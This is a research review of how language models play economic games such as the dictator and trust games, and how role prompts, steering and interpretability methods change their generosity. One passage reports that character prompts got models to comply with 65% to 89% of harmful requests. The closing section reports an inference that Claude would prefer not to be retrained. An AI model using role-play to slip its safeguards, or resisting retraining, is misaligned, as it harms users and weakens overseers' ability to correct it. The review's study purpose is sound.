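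## Can a prompt reproduce the spread of human choices?

In the studies that compared whole distributions of choices, prompting a model to play a game did not reproduce the spread of human choices. The methods that come closer use data on real people to set how many simulated players are selfish, fair-minded or generous.

### The average, the spread and one person's choice

Researchers may want a simulation to match the average human choice, the spread of choices across a group, or the choice of one particular person. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose 100 dictators have $10 each and their gifts fit Engel's figures, so that 36 give nothing, 17 give half, 5 give everything, and the average gift is $2.80. The numbers of people giving other amounts are invented.

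| Gift | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A model that always answers "$3" nearly matches the average gift of $2.80, but it names a randomly chosen person's exact gift only 9% of the time. Always answering "$0" is the best way to guess one person's exact gift and is right 36% of the time, but it makes the average $2.80 too low. A model that gave each amount exactly as often as people do would get both the average and the spread right, but it would name a given person's gift only 19% of the time because it picks its answers at random.

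### A Turing test for choices

The best-known claim that chatbots choose like people comes from *A Turing Test* by Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. They had two March 2023 versions of ChatGPT play six games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. ChatGPT-3 (their name for the version built on GPT-3.5) and ChatGPT-4 played each role at least 30 times. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who played in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for running economic games in classrooms.

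The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant.", so the chatbots answered as assistants and not as simulated people. Both chatbots were more generous than the students. ChatGPT-4 gave away $50 of its $100 in all 30 dictator games, while people gave $25.68 on average. ChatGPT-4 did the same when the prompt told it to act as a mathematician, a journalist or a teacher. In the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people.

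Mei and colleagues compared choices with the kind of Turing test that Wang and colleagues ran, in which the choice more common among people counts as more likely to be human. They drew 10,000 pairs of choices for each role in each game, and also compared people with other people as a benchmark. The table shows the dictator game results.

| Compared with a random person | Average gift | More likely to be human | Tied | Less likely to be human |
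|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | $25.68 | 39.7% | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT-3 | $35.17 | 14.3% | 10.4% | 75.4% |
| ChatGPT-4 | $50.00 | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |

ChatGPT-3 came closer to the human average, and its gifts ranged from $20 to $80. It still did far worse than ChatGPT-4, which gave the same amount every time.

We can see why from Engel's figures. A model that always gives half loses only to the 36% of people who give nothing. It ties with the 17% who also give half and beats the other 47%, provided that zero is the only amount more common than half. Another amount could be more common than half only if more than 17% of people gave it. That seems very unlikely, because half was the second most common amount, after zero, in Capraro and colleagues' collection of experiments.

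ChatGPT-4 did even better as the proposer in the ultimatum game. It offered $50 every time, which was the most common human offer, so it won 66.1% of draws and tied the rest. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot that always makes the most common human choice will always win or tie. They also describe a stricter judge, who knows how both the chatbot and people behave. A judge who knew that a model always gives half could identify it whenever the person gave any other amount, which happens 83% of the time in Engel's data.

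They defend the comparison by arguing that the chatbot's choices come from a single system, and that one person who played 30 times might also repeat an answer. This is a fair defence of the claim that ChatGPT-4 behaves like *a* person, since many people split evenly. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites the result as evidence that ChatGPT-4 reproduces human distributions, whereas Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots' choices were more concentrated than people's. In the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, Wadley warns that this narrowness matters for tasks such as policymaking and product design, where differences between people are important.

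### Measures of spread

The standard deviation shows how widely answers vary around their own average, but two groups can have similar standard deviations and very different choices. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. For two groups of the same size, it is the average gap between paired gifts when both groups are lined up from the smallest gift to the largest. If a model always gives $5, the gap is $5 for each of the 36 people who gave nothing, $4 for each of the 7 who gave $1, and so on. The average over all 100 people is $3.04.

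The next table shows the three measures for the 100 invented dictators. The Turing test column gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against a random person.

| Model's answers | Average | Standard deviation | Turing test | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the 100 people | $2.80 | $2.87 | 38 / 24 / 38 | $0 |
| Always $0 | $0 | $0 | 64 / 36 / 0 | $2.80 |
| Always $3 | $3.00 | $0 | 20 / 27 / 53 | $2.42 |
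| Always $5 | $5.00 | $0 | 47 / 17 / 36 | $3.04 |
| $0 or $5, equally often | $2.50 | $2.50 | 55.5 / 26.5 / 18 | $0.96 |

An exact copy of the group does worse on the Turing test than either a model that always keeps everything or one that always gives half. The model that alternates between giving nothing and giving half has a standard deviation close to people's, but it never gives the other amounts that people gave. Most of the models in Ma's study clustered this way.

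*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, added the Wasserstein distance for this reason. It compared 50 valid answers per game from each of 17 model versions with those of the MobLab players. On its scale, the flagship models of mid-2024 were 20.5 (Mistral Large 2) to 24.0 (GPT-4o) away from people. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro, the flagships were only 4.5 to 12.5 away from one another, so they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

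The two measures also give different results for which models are most human. Of the five flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate on the Turing test, at 46.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest, at 29.9%. Yet their distances from people were almost identical (22.3 and 22.2). Gemini lost many comparisons because it often offered $90 or more out of $100 in the ultimatum game, which people rarely do. Llama won more often by sticking to common choices, but it missed much of the range of human choices.

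### Do stronger models vary less?

The evidence is mixed, partly because a "stronger" model can mean a newer one or a larger one. Xie, Liu and colleagues found that an old version, GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, came closest to people, probably because its answers were fairly diverse. A later version of GPT-4 gave more concentrated answers than earlier ones in every game except one about risk, and updates to GPT-3.5 narrowed its answers in three games. The smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models also gave more varied answers than the larger ones.

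In Teo's experiment, larger models varied slightly more in their first contribution to a public goods game, the opposite of the Llama 3 comparison. The experiment covered 360 combinations of settings and used only the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so differences between companies couldn't affect the result. The chat versions varied about as much as the versions with only pretraining, so post-training doesn't seem to have narrowed this family's choices. Teo is an independent researcher, and the paper is a working draft. Its result for size differs from the Llama 3 result even though the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, falls within Teo's range and Xie, Liu and colleagues also included a public goods game. The effect of size may differ between families of models.

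Neither comparison includes a model from 2026. The most recent evidence in dictator games comes from Polachek and colleagues' study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated one answer at most stakes. This suggests that the problem persists in newer models, but it is a result from one model under an unusual prompt.

Teo also found that raising the temperature widened the spread. But when a model names an amount in a single token, a higher temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "5" a probability of 98%, and "4" and "0" 1% each. At a temperature of 2, these become about 83%, 8% and 8%. The model now chooses both $0 and $4 more often, but "0" won't become more likely than "5" at any temperature. People choose zero about twice as often as half, so raising this model's temperature adds variety without reproducing the mix of human choices.

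### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can avoid the problem of repeated answers by asking for the spread directly. In their prediction prompt, Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 each set of instructions, then asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country of the experiment facing the same decision and to estimate how many would make each choice. For the experiment with ten $1 bills, GPT-4 estimated that 200 people would keep everything, 350 would split the money evenly, 50 would give everything away, and the remaining 400 would choose other splits.

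GPT-4 correctly predicted that human choices would peak at nothing, half and everything, but it got the heights of the peaks wrong. The table compares its predictions with human choices in the 41 studies that reported full distributions. The last row gives the remaining share of choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
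| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

Across all 94 versions of the standard game, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4%, while people gave 30.6% on average. It overestimated generosity in 74 of the versions. The errors were larger in less familiar games. In games where the dictator could also take money, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 17.6%, while people on average took 16.7%. In the all-or-nothing game with the verb "boost", it predicted that 36.8% would choose the generous option, but 5% did. The peaks at nothing and half may be flatter in the predictions partly because, when GPT-4 gave one figure for a range of amounts, Capraro and colleagues divided it evenly among those amounts.

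Even so, GPT-4's predictions were much more varied than its own choices. It predicted that only 15.7% of people would give half, but ChatGPT-4 gave half in every one of Mei and colleagues' games. The versions may have differed, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn a good deal about how people vary without showing it in its own play. A researcher could therefore create a varied group of simulated players by drawing their choices at random from the predicted shares. However, about 22 in every 100 would give everything away, compared with eight or nine in every 100 real people.

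Capraro and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 did better on older studies, which its training data could have included. The year of publication made no significant difference, and neither did the number of citations or whether the participants were students, so the excess generosity doesn't seem to come from a particular kind of study. It would also be hard to correct for, because the error ranged from about 12 percentage points in the standard game to 34 in games with an option to take.

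### Mixtures of simulated players

Another approach, which Horton and colleagues also used, is to simulate several kinds of player and adjust how many there are of each. Mei and colleagues' own analysis shows why one kind isn't enough. They assumed that every player values an outcome at

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

and looked for the b that best fitted the choices across all the games. It was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. In the dictator game, a player with b = 0.6 values each dollar kept at 0.6 and each dollar given away at 0.4, and so keeps everything. The weight that fits people best overall thus describes only about a third of dictators. A b of 0.5 is no better for explaining ChatGPT-4's even splits, because every division of $100 then has the same value. Mei and colleagues point this out, and also try a formula that uses the square roots of the payoffs, which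 does favour equal splits.

The 100 invented dictators are much easier to imitate with a mixture of player types. Suppose a model can reliably play a selfish person who gives nothing, a fair person who gives half and an altruist who gives everything. A group of 52 selfish, 40 fair and 8 altruistic players gives $2.80 on average, and its Wasserstein distance from the invented dictators is $0.64. With equal numbers of each type, the average would be $5 and the distance $2.20, so a good simulation needs proportions taken from human data.

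A mixture of prompts that fits one game might be overfitted to it, however. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a $20 dictator game in which people offer between $6 and $9. A model told "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would match them well, but the instruction would make no sense in a game with $5. A model told "You are self-interested but fair" might match them too, and that instruction would make sense with any sum. Manning and Horton therefore allow only prompts that come from a theory of why people choose as they do. They fit the proportions of the mixture to one game and check it on a related game before using it to predict choices in new ones.

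Manning and Horton tested the method with GPT-4o on a different kind of game. Each player asks for a sum between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the opponent also gets a bonus. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. The prompts described players who reason different numbers of steps ahead, and they fitted the proportions of these players to fewer than 200 human choices from a 2012 study by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein.

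On four new versions of the game, the fitted mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions. Prompts with no theory behind them, such as descriptions of historical figures or Myers-Briggs types (the scheme Ma used), did much worse. They sometimes matched people in one version but failed in others.

Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the mixture gave the choices people made 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o gave them, and 1.38 and 1.48 times the probability that two standard theories gave them.

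This is the strongest evidence that simulated variety can carry over to new situations, because the researchers built the mixture months before they created the games. But all the games were derived from the one they had fitted the mixture to. These games involve guessing what an opponent will do, whereas the dictator game involves only how much the dictator cares about someone else. A dictator game would need its own mixture, with proportions measured in people.

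### Profiles from people's past play

Researchers can also build the simulated group from records of individual people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one language model read what each participant had done in an earlier experiment, along with any messages and survey answers. It then wrote a profile scoring the participant from 0 to 10 on features such as those in theories of cooperation or bargaining, but only on features for which the record contained direct evidence. A second model played new games with these profiles in its prompt. If the profiles describe many selfish people and some generous ones, the simulated group should have a similar mix.

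The researchers tried this on public goods games, three-way bargaining and the money-request games from Manning and Horton. They had 3,691 participant records for the public goods games alone. They selected features by how much each improved the simulation in one set of experiments, then tested the selected profiles on different people playing under different rules.

In all three kinds of game, profiles with a single well-chosen feature matched the human distributions better than no profile or general-purpose collections of personas. Adding more features brought no clear benefit, and some single features gave a worse match than no profile. Adding detail to a prompt therefore does not necessarily improve the match, which fits the weak effects of age and marital status in Ma's study. Na and colleagues also mention research in which increasingly detailed personas made the simulated people less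 distinct from one another.

Profiles from one kind of game worked less reliably in another. A profile from public goods games might improve simulated bargaining only a little, or make it less accurate than with no profile. Expectations about the other players, for instance, affect contributions to a group but not gifts in a dictator game.

The researchers' measure also limits the result for public goods games. They compared how close each group came to the most it could earn, not how much each player contributed. In a group of four with $10 each and a pot that doubles, the players earn $40 together if nobody contributes and $80 if everybody contributes everything. A group that earns $60 is halfway between the two and scores 0.5, whether two players contribute everything and two contribute nothing or all four contribute half. A simulation could therefore match the scores of human groups and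 still get the spread of individual choices wrong.

### Training on human choices

Instead of changing the prompt, developers can train a model further on the choices people made in experiments. Such training usually rewards the model for giving a high probability to what each person actually did. The average penalty is

−Σ p_i ln(q_i)

where p_i is the share of people who chose option i and q_i is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when the two are equal for every option, so a model can't do well by naming the commonest answer every time.

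Suppose 60 out of 100 people give nothing and 40 give half. A model that assigns 98% probability to giving half and 2% to giving nothing has an average penalty of about 2.36, because it gave the most common choice almost no chance. A model that assigns 60% to nothing and 40% to half has a penalty of about 0.67, the lowest possible. Training on this penalty therefore teaches the model to match the spread of human choices, which ordinary post-training for an assistant doesn't aim to do.

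Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on choices from many psychology experiments, is the best-known example of a model trained on human choices. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that Kolluri and colleagues similarly trained a model on answers from past social science experiments. Its answers were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers than the original model's, and it outperformed GPT-4o by 15%. Those figures cover a wide range of questions, so they are weak evidence about economic games in particular.

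Teo doubts that training or prompting can close the gap. He argues that people's choices combine the solution a perfectly rational player would reach with a correction for the limits of human thinking, and that a language model reproduces only the rational solution, which it has learned from textbooks. This may describe some strategic games, but it fails in the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to keep everything. Teo's own review of the evidence reports that models split the money more fairly than people do.

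Predicting what one particular person will do is harder than matching a group. Na and colleagues tested whether they could match groups of new participants, but not whether a profile predicted the same person's choice in another game. They cite a study of many behavioural experiments by Binz and colleagues, which found that adding participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers to the prompt hardly improved predictions of individual responses. Past choices in the same game may help more, but a dictator in a typical experiment makes only one choice. Without other information about that person, even a perfectly trained model could only predict about a 36% chance that they will give nothing.

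## Why does the role change the choice?

At least four explanations could account for why a model's choices change when a prompt asks it to act as a human participant instead of an assistant. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions. Researchers can rarely tell them apart from choices alone, because most of them are consistent with an even split. Researchers have therefore begun to record and alter models' internal activity as they answer.

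### Four explanations

Developers may have trained the assistant to be fair, and it may stay fair when a prompt gives it a human role. It would then keep splitting money evenly unless the prompt described someone plainly selfish. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* attributes models' departures from human choices to post-training that rewards honesty and helpfulness, and suggests that they would choose more like people without it. Teo's comparison is evidence against this, since the Qwen chat models varied about as much in a public goods game as the versions with only pretraining.

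The model may instead be reproducing what was written about these experiments in its training data. The word "participant" would call up the published results for people, who most often give nothing or half. An AI label might call up newer papers, in which ChatGPT gives $50 out of $100. If this explanation is right, the model's choices should be human-like in famous games and less so in unfamiliar ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which looks for memorised questions in knowledge tests, notes that paraphrasing can defeat word-for-word recall, but only new material can expose knowledge spread over many texts. A model's information about the dictator game is almost certainly spread over many texts, so rewording the instructions is only a partial check.

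A third possibility is that the assistant gives money away because it can't spend it. If so, the model should give less when it plays a person, who would need money for things like rent.

Finally, the model may be guessing what the experimenter wants. Psychologists call it a demand effect when human participants work out the purpose of a study and behave accordingly. Post-training rewards answers that people like, so a chat model may be especially prone to this. It could take "You are a helpful assistant" as a hint to be generous, and "act as a human" as a hint to be a little selfish. DeepSeek-R1 openly did something like this when it weighed two readings of the researchers' request before making an offer.

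| Explanation | Expected gift in the human role | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained fairness persists | About the same as the assistant's | The same model splits just as evenly before post-training |
| Recall of experiments | Close to published human results | Choices are just as human-like in games nobody has published |
| Nothing to gain | Smaller than the assistant's | The assistant also gives away half of something it can use |
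| Guessing the experimenter's aim | Whatever the wording hints at | Choices stay the same when the prompt states a different purpose |

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activation, which the next layer uses. Anyone who has the model's weights (its parameters) can record these activations and change them while the model generates text, so nearly all of this research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

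To find the part of the activation that goes with a trait, researchers run the model with and without the trait, average the activations in each condition, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v. They can then score any new activation h by how far it lies along v, or push the model along v as it answers:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets how hard they push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. This is called steering. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) for generous answers and (1, 2) for selfish ones. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Steering an activation of (3, 7) with α = 0.5 would give (5, 7), changing only the number that differs between generous and selfish answers.

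Recording a model's activations shows only that a direction correlates with a behaviour. If steering along that direction changes the behaviour, the direction has some effect on it, although strong enough steering in almost any direction will change something.

### How far a role takes a model from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this method to measure how far a model is from its default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They collected 1,200 answers per role, using five system prompts and 240 questions, and averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character. They did the same for each model answering as itself.

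Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from roles such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with a correlation above 0.92 between models. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles that a model had played fully.

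The researchers next took 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models who they were. Without steering, a model typically took on the role but still called itself an AI. Qwen, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steered Qwen often invented a human life, while Gemma usually took on a nonhuman identity and Llama split evenly between the two.

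The "human decision maker" role in human-participant prompts is less specific than "economist", so if a model told to be an economist still answers as an AI, a model told to be a human decision maker may do the same. That would help its trained fairness persist, but it would also leave the model with no more use for money than before, so the finding can't distinguish between these two explanations.

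Lu and colleagues also compared the default assistant with 240 traits. "Generous" was among the five closest traits in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. This modestly supports the idea that the default character is generous, at least as these models represent it. The study included no games about money.

The assistant's character seems to come partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered two pretrained-only models towards the assistant persona, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly or kind. This fits the persona selection account, in which post-training selects a character the model has already learned. If so, a model with no post-training might also share money when the text suggests a helpful professional, which would make the test in the table less conclusive.

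However, training ties a model only loosely to its default persona. Lu and colleagues also prompted models to play characters likely to go along with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these requests, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a character. A role can therefore override trained behaviour when the prompt pushes strongly enough, but "You are a human decision maker" doesn't push the model at all.

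### Internal features that a character keeps

A single axis can show that a role is close to the assistant, but not what the two have in common. Researchers can get a more detailed view from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few parts taken from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ f_i · d_i

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a fixed direction, and each f_i is the strength of that direction. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f_i are zero for any one token. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. Features are often easier to interpret than raw activations, because many of them are active only for a recognisable topic or manner, such as dogs or childlike speech. People still have to work out what each feature means, usually by steering with it and seeing what changes.

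*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as the assistant, answered them as a character assigned by a prompt such as "You are Jane, an English teacher", or wrote a story. The other characters were a janitor, a factory robot and a dog. The researchers collected 42,500 samples and kept only features that were active often, differed between settings and, in most cases, held up when the prompt was reworded. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late layer.

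At the middle layer, the assistant shared 44 of these features with the assigned characters but only 7 with the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. An early-layer feature tied to being an AI was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, except for that early-layer feature.

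The characters did have an effect of their own. Danilov and colleagues describe an "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model speaks as a character instead of commenting from outside. One feature linked to this mode was active in 4% of assistant samples, in nearly all samples for the janitor, robot and dog, and in every story. It was active in 45% of samples for Jane, who was the character most like the assistant on several measures.

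The researchers repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained autoencoders. At the middle layer, the assistant shared 27 features with the characters and 2 with the stories.

A human participant in an experiment is more like Jane than like the dog. If the result carries over to economic games, a model told to be a participant would keep much of the assistant's character while deciding how much to give, as it must for its trained fairness to persist. That would also help explain why GPT-4o gave about the same amount whatever person Ma described, although GPT-4o is a different and much larger model.

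But the study did not involve sharing money, and its emotional messages were bound to bring out features for comforting people. The assistant and the assigned characters also replied to a user, while the stories addressed nobody. Some of the features that the assistant and characters share may come from answering a person, for example by offering help or asking whether there are further questions, and need not affect how the model divides $10.

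A researcher could test this by having the model write a story about a dictator game participant who opens an envelope of ten $1 bills, then comparing what the character leaves for the other player with what the model leaves when told to be that participant. If trained fairness affects the roles a model is assigned but not the characters it writes about, the fictional participants should keep everything more often. The test wouldn't rule out recall, since the model could base the story on accounts of such experiments in its training data.

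### Features behind generous and selfish choices

Two studies looked inside models while they were dividing money. In one, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave away 46.4% on average as a "decision maker", 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. The word "generous" hardly changed the average, as one would expect if training had already made the model generous by default, while "selfish" cut it by more than half. The textbook selfish dictator gives nothing, so the 22.1% suggests that some fairness remains even under a direct instruction to be selfish.

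The researchers then selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that differed most consistently between the two prompts across nine wordings. To test whether these features affected the model's choice, they used activation patching: they ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt.

The researchers had sorted the features by whether they were more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning or on quick judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive. Patching 328 reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Patching a similar number of quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching random ones lowered it by 0.6.

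Zhang and colleagues also combined the reasoning and quick-judgement features into a steering direction and applied it with neither "generous" nor "selfish" in the prompt. Generous steering moved gifts towards an even split, and selfish steering moved them towards zero. The same direction worked in games they hadn't used to find it. As the sender in a trust game, the model passed on 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Its answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the steering wasn't simply making every number larger.

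The direction works across games, which is evidence against a narrow form of the recall explanation, in which the model stores a separate published answer for each game. The model seems to use something more general, such as a concept of generosity, though it could have learned that concept from reading about people. The study does not address the guessing explanation, because a prompt containing the word "selfish" makes it obvious what the experimenter wants.

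The unsteered trust game result also fits poorly with general generosity. The model gave away nearly half of its money in the dictator game but sent only a sixth in the trust game, where the other player could have returned some of it. The even split may be a response to tasks that look like dividing a sum, rather than a sign of generosity.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 general moral dilemmas, on matters such as charity and helping co-workers, with instructions to be altruistic or not. They used the difference between the average activations under the two instructions as a direction for altruism. Steering the model along this direction in a $100 dictator game raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. Because the direction came from dilemmas rather than a game, this is further evidence that models reuse a general concept of altruism.

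Steering away from altruism worked much less well. Gifts fell slightly at first and then rose when the researchers steered more strongly, which suggests that selfishness isn't simply the opposite of altruism inside this model. Strong steering in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

The unsteered gift of $15 is low for a chat model, about what one would expect from a fairly selfish person. With no instruction about altruism, Qwen answered much as it did when the prompt encouraged self-interest. Llama showed the reverse pattern in Zhang and colleagues' study, where its default was close to generous. Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen model of the same size gave more than people do when it played as "a helpful assistant".

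Sun and Zhang called the player "Agent 1", a term typical of game theory textbooks, where the right answer is to keep the money. The label may have led the model to recall that answer, which could explain why the result differed from Wang and colleagues'. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in other ways.

Sun and Zhang also built a separate direction for how altruistic the model expects others to be. It changed the model's predictions about another player more than the direction for the model's own altruism did, so the two are partly distinct. This may be why GPT-4 could predict varied gifts from people while always giving half itself. A prompt to act as a human participant falls between these two tasks, because the model makes the choice itself but on behalf of someone else. It isn't known which of the two representations the model uses in that case.

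Sun and Zhang also steered the model towards forgiveness in a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it. Another model rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money, and its answers described rebuilding confidence with small amounts of around $30. The reasons a model gives for a gift are therefore weak evidence about which of the four explanations is right.

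### What a model has read about people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson trained copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and policy briefs. The documents described the same uses of AI assistants, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played trust games with $10, and those trained on documents about helpful users generally sent more money than those trained on documents about exploitative ones.

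The researchers tested whether this gap arose because the training had shifted the model's persona. All the trained copies had moved away from the assistant along the Assistant Axis, and the exploitative ones had moved furthest. But when the researchers limited this drift by keeping activations from falling below a set level on the axis, the average amounts fell from $5.78 to $5.55 for the helpful copies and from $4.01 to $3.29 for the exploitative ones. The gap grew from about $1.77 to $2.26.

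They also steered the original and trained models along a direction that combined Lu and colleagues' roles and traits. This changed the amounts sent by at most $0.09, whereas the two kinds of copy differed by $1.66 without steering in that test. The Assistant Axis had the largest effect of any direction they tried on the original model, at $0.42. They conclude that personas change along with the beliefs a model acquires about people, but don't cause the change in behaviour.

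The natural gap here is between two models with different training, not between a human-participant prompt and an assistant prompt. The $0.42 result comes closest to testing the role itself, because it shows what happens when researchers steer an unmodified model along the axis. It suggests that making a model somewhat less like the assistant doesn't by itself change much about how it handles money. But the researchers matched the steering strength to differences between trained copies, and that may be far too weak to make a model take on a human identity. The amount passed in a trust game also depends on what the sender expects to get back, which could partly hide a change in generosity.

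The training results support the recall explanation only loosely. What a model reads about people clearly affects how it treats them, but the effect doesn't always match the content. In a version of the dictator game where the gift was tripled, the original Qwen3-32B gave a person none of its $10. Copies trained on documents about exploitative users gave $3.02 on average, with large differences between training runs. When the researchers rewrote those documents to leave out how assistants behave, the copies gave $9.39. Reading about exploitative people made the model more generous in this game, which is hard to predict from the documents. The original model's refusal to give anything also fits poorly with the view that post-training makes assistants fair, because Qwen3-32B is a chat model and had no use for the money it kept.

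### How far the results carry

The models in these studies have 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the two studies that traced giving to internal directions used models with 7 and 8 billion. Companies don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The finding that assigned roles stay partly attached to the assistant is the most likely to hold more widely, because it appeared in Gemma and Llama with separate autoencoders, and Lu and colleagues saw something similar in larger models. The default level of generosity is the least likely to hold, since Llama gave away 46% and two Qwen models gave 15% and 0% under different prompts.

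*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reviews studies in which steering was of limited use, had harmful side effects or failed in situations unlike the ones used to find the steering direction, and recommends caution until researchers have validated it further. Steering that raises a gift from $15 to $55 shows that the model can represent generosity in a usable way, but not that changing the role in the prompt works through the same mechanism.

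None of these studies compared a human chooser with an AI chooser while the model was dividing money, but their methods would allow it. A researcher could record activations under "You are a human decision maker" and "You are an AI decision maker", subtract one average from the other, and steer the model with the resulting direction under a prompt that names no role. If this changed gifts about as much as switching the prompts does, the direction would capture much of the role's effect. The researcher could also check how closely it lines up with the direction from selfish to generous. A close match would mean that taking the human role largely makes this model less generous.

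None of these experiments tests whether the model is guessing the experimenter's aim. That would need a separate comparison, with the role held fixed and the prompt stating different purposes, for example that the study is about generosity, profit or arithmetic. If the stated purpose shifted gifts as much as the role did, and along a similar internal direction, a human-participant prompt would be acting mainly as a hint about which answer to give.

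## Which choice, if either, is the model's own preference?

Suppose a researcher gives a model $100 to divide in a dictator game. It gives away $50 when prompted as an assistant and $20 when told to answer as a typical human participant. The researcher has averaged both figures over many wordings and kept the recipient the same, so the $30 gap comes from the role. These numbers are invented but plausible, since most chat models split evenly as assistants and people give $28 on average.

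If a preference is just a regular pattern in choices, as Cook and colleagues use the word, this model has two, one for each prompt. To call one of them the model's own, we have to decide what "the model" is. It could be the trained network, which can continue text in almost any voice, or the assistant character, which answers when the prompt doesn't ask for another character. Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from this ambiguity.

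There are four main views. The first is that the $50 the model chooses as the assistant is its own preference, because the assistant is its default character. The second is that neither amount is its own preference, because every answer is role-play. The third is that only a leaning that persists when the role changes counts as the model's own. The fourth is that the $20 it chooses when simulating a person is a belief about people, not a preference. Someone can hold both the first and fourth views.

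### The assistant as the default character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, set out a theory of what the assistant character is. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, because predicting text well requires working out what its writers and characters want and believe. Post-training then narrows down which persona the assistant is. Each training example counts as evidence, shifting weight toward possible versions of the assistant that would have given the example's reply and away from those that wouldn't have.

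Suppose, using invented numbers, that before post-training the network gives equal weight to a considerate assistant and a shrewd one. The considerate one would give a certain patient reply 90% of the time and the shrewd one 30%. One training example with that reply raises the weight on the considerate assistant to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the considerate assistant splits money evenly 80% of the time and the shrewd one 20%, the two examples raise the chance of an even split from 50% to 74%, although neither mentions money. The theory can therefore explain why a model might divide $100 evenly even if its developers never trained it on dictator games.

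Training has had stranger effects of this kind. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

They attribute preferences to the assistant and hesitate to attribute any to the network, much as readers attribute motives to a character in a novel and not to the paper it is printed on. This helps them make predictions. For example, they infer from Claude's preference against answering harmful requests that Claude would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. So on their theory the $50 is the assistant's preference. It is the model's own only if "the model" means the assistant, as "Claude" does when people use the name for the assistant they talk to.

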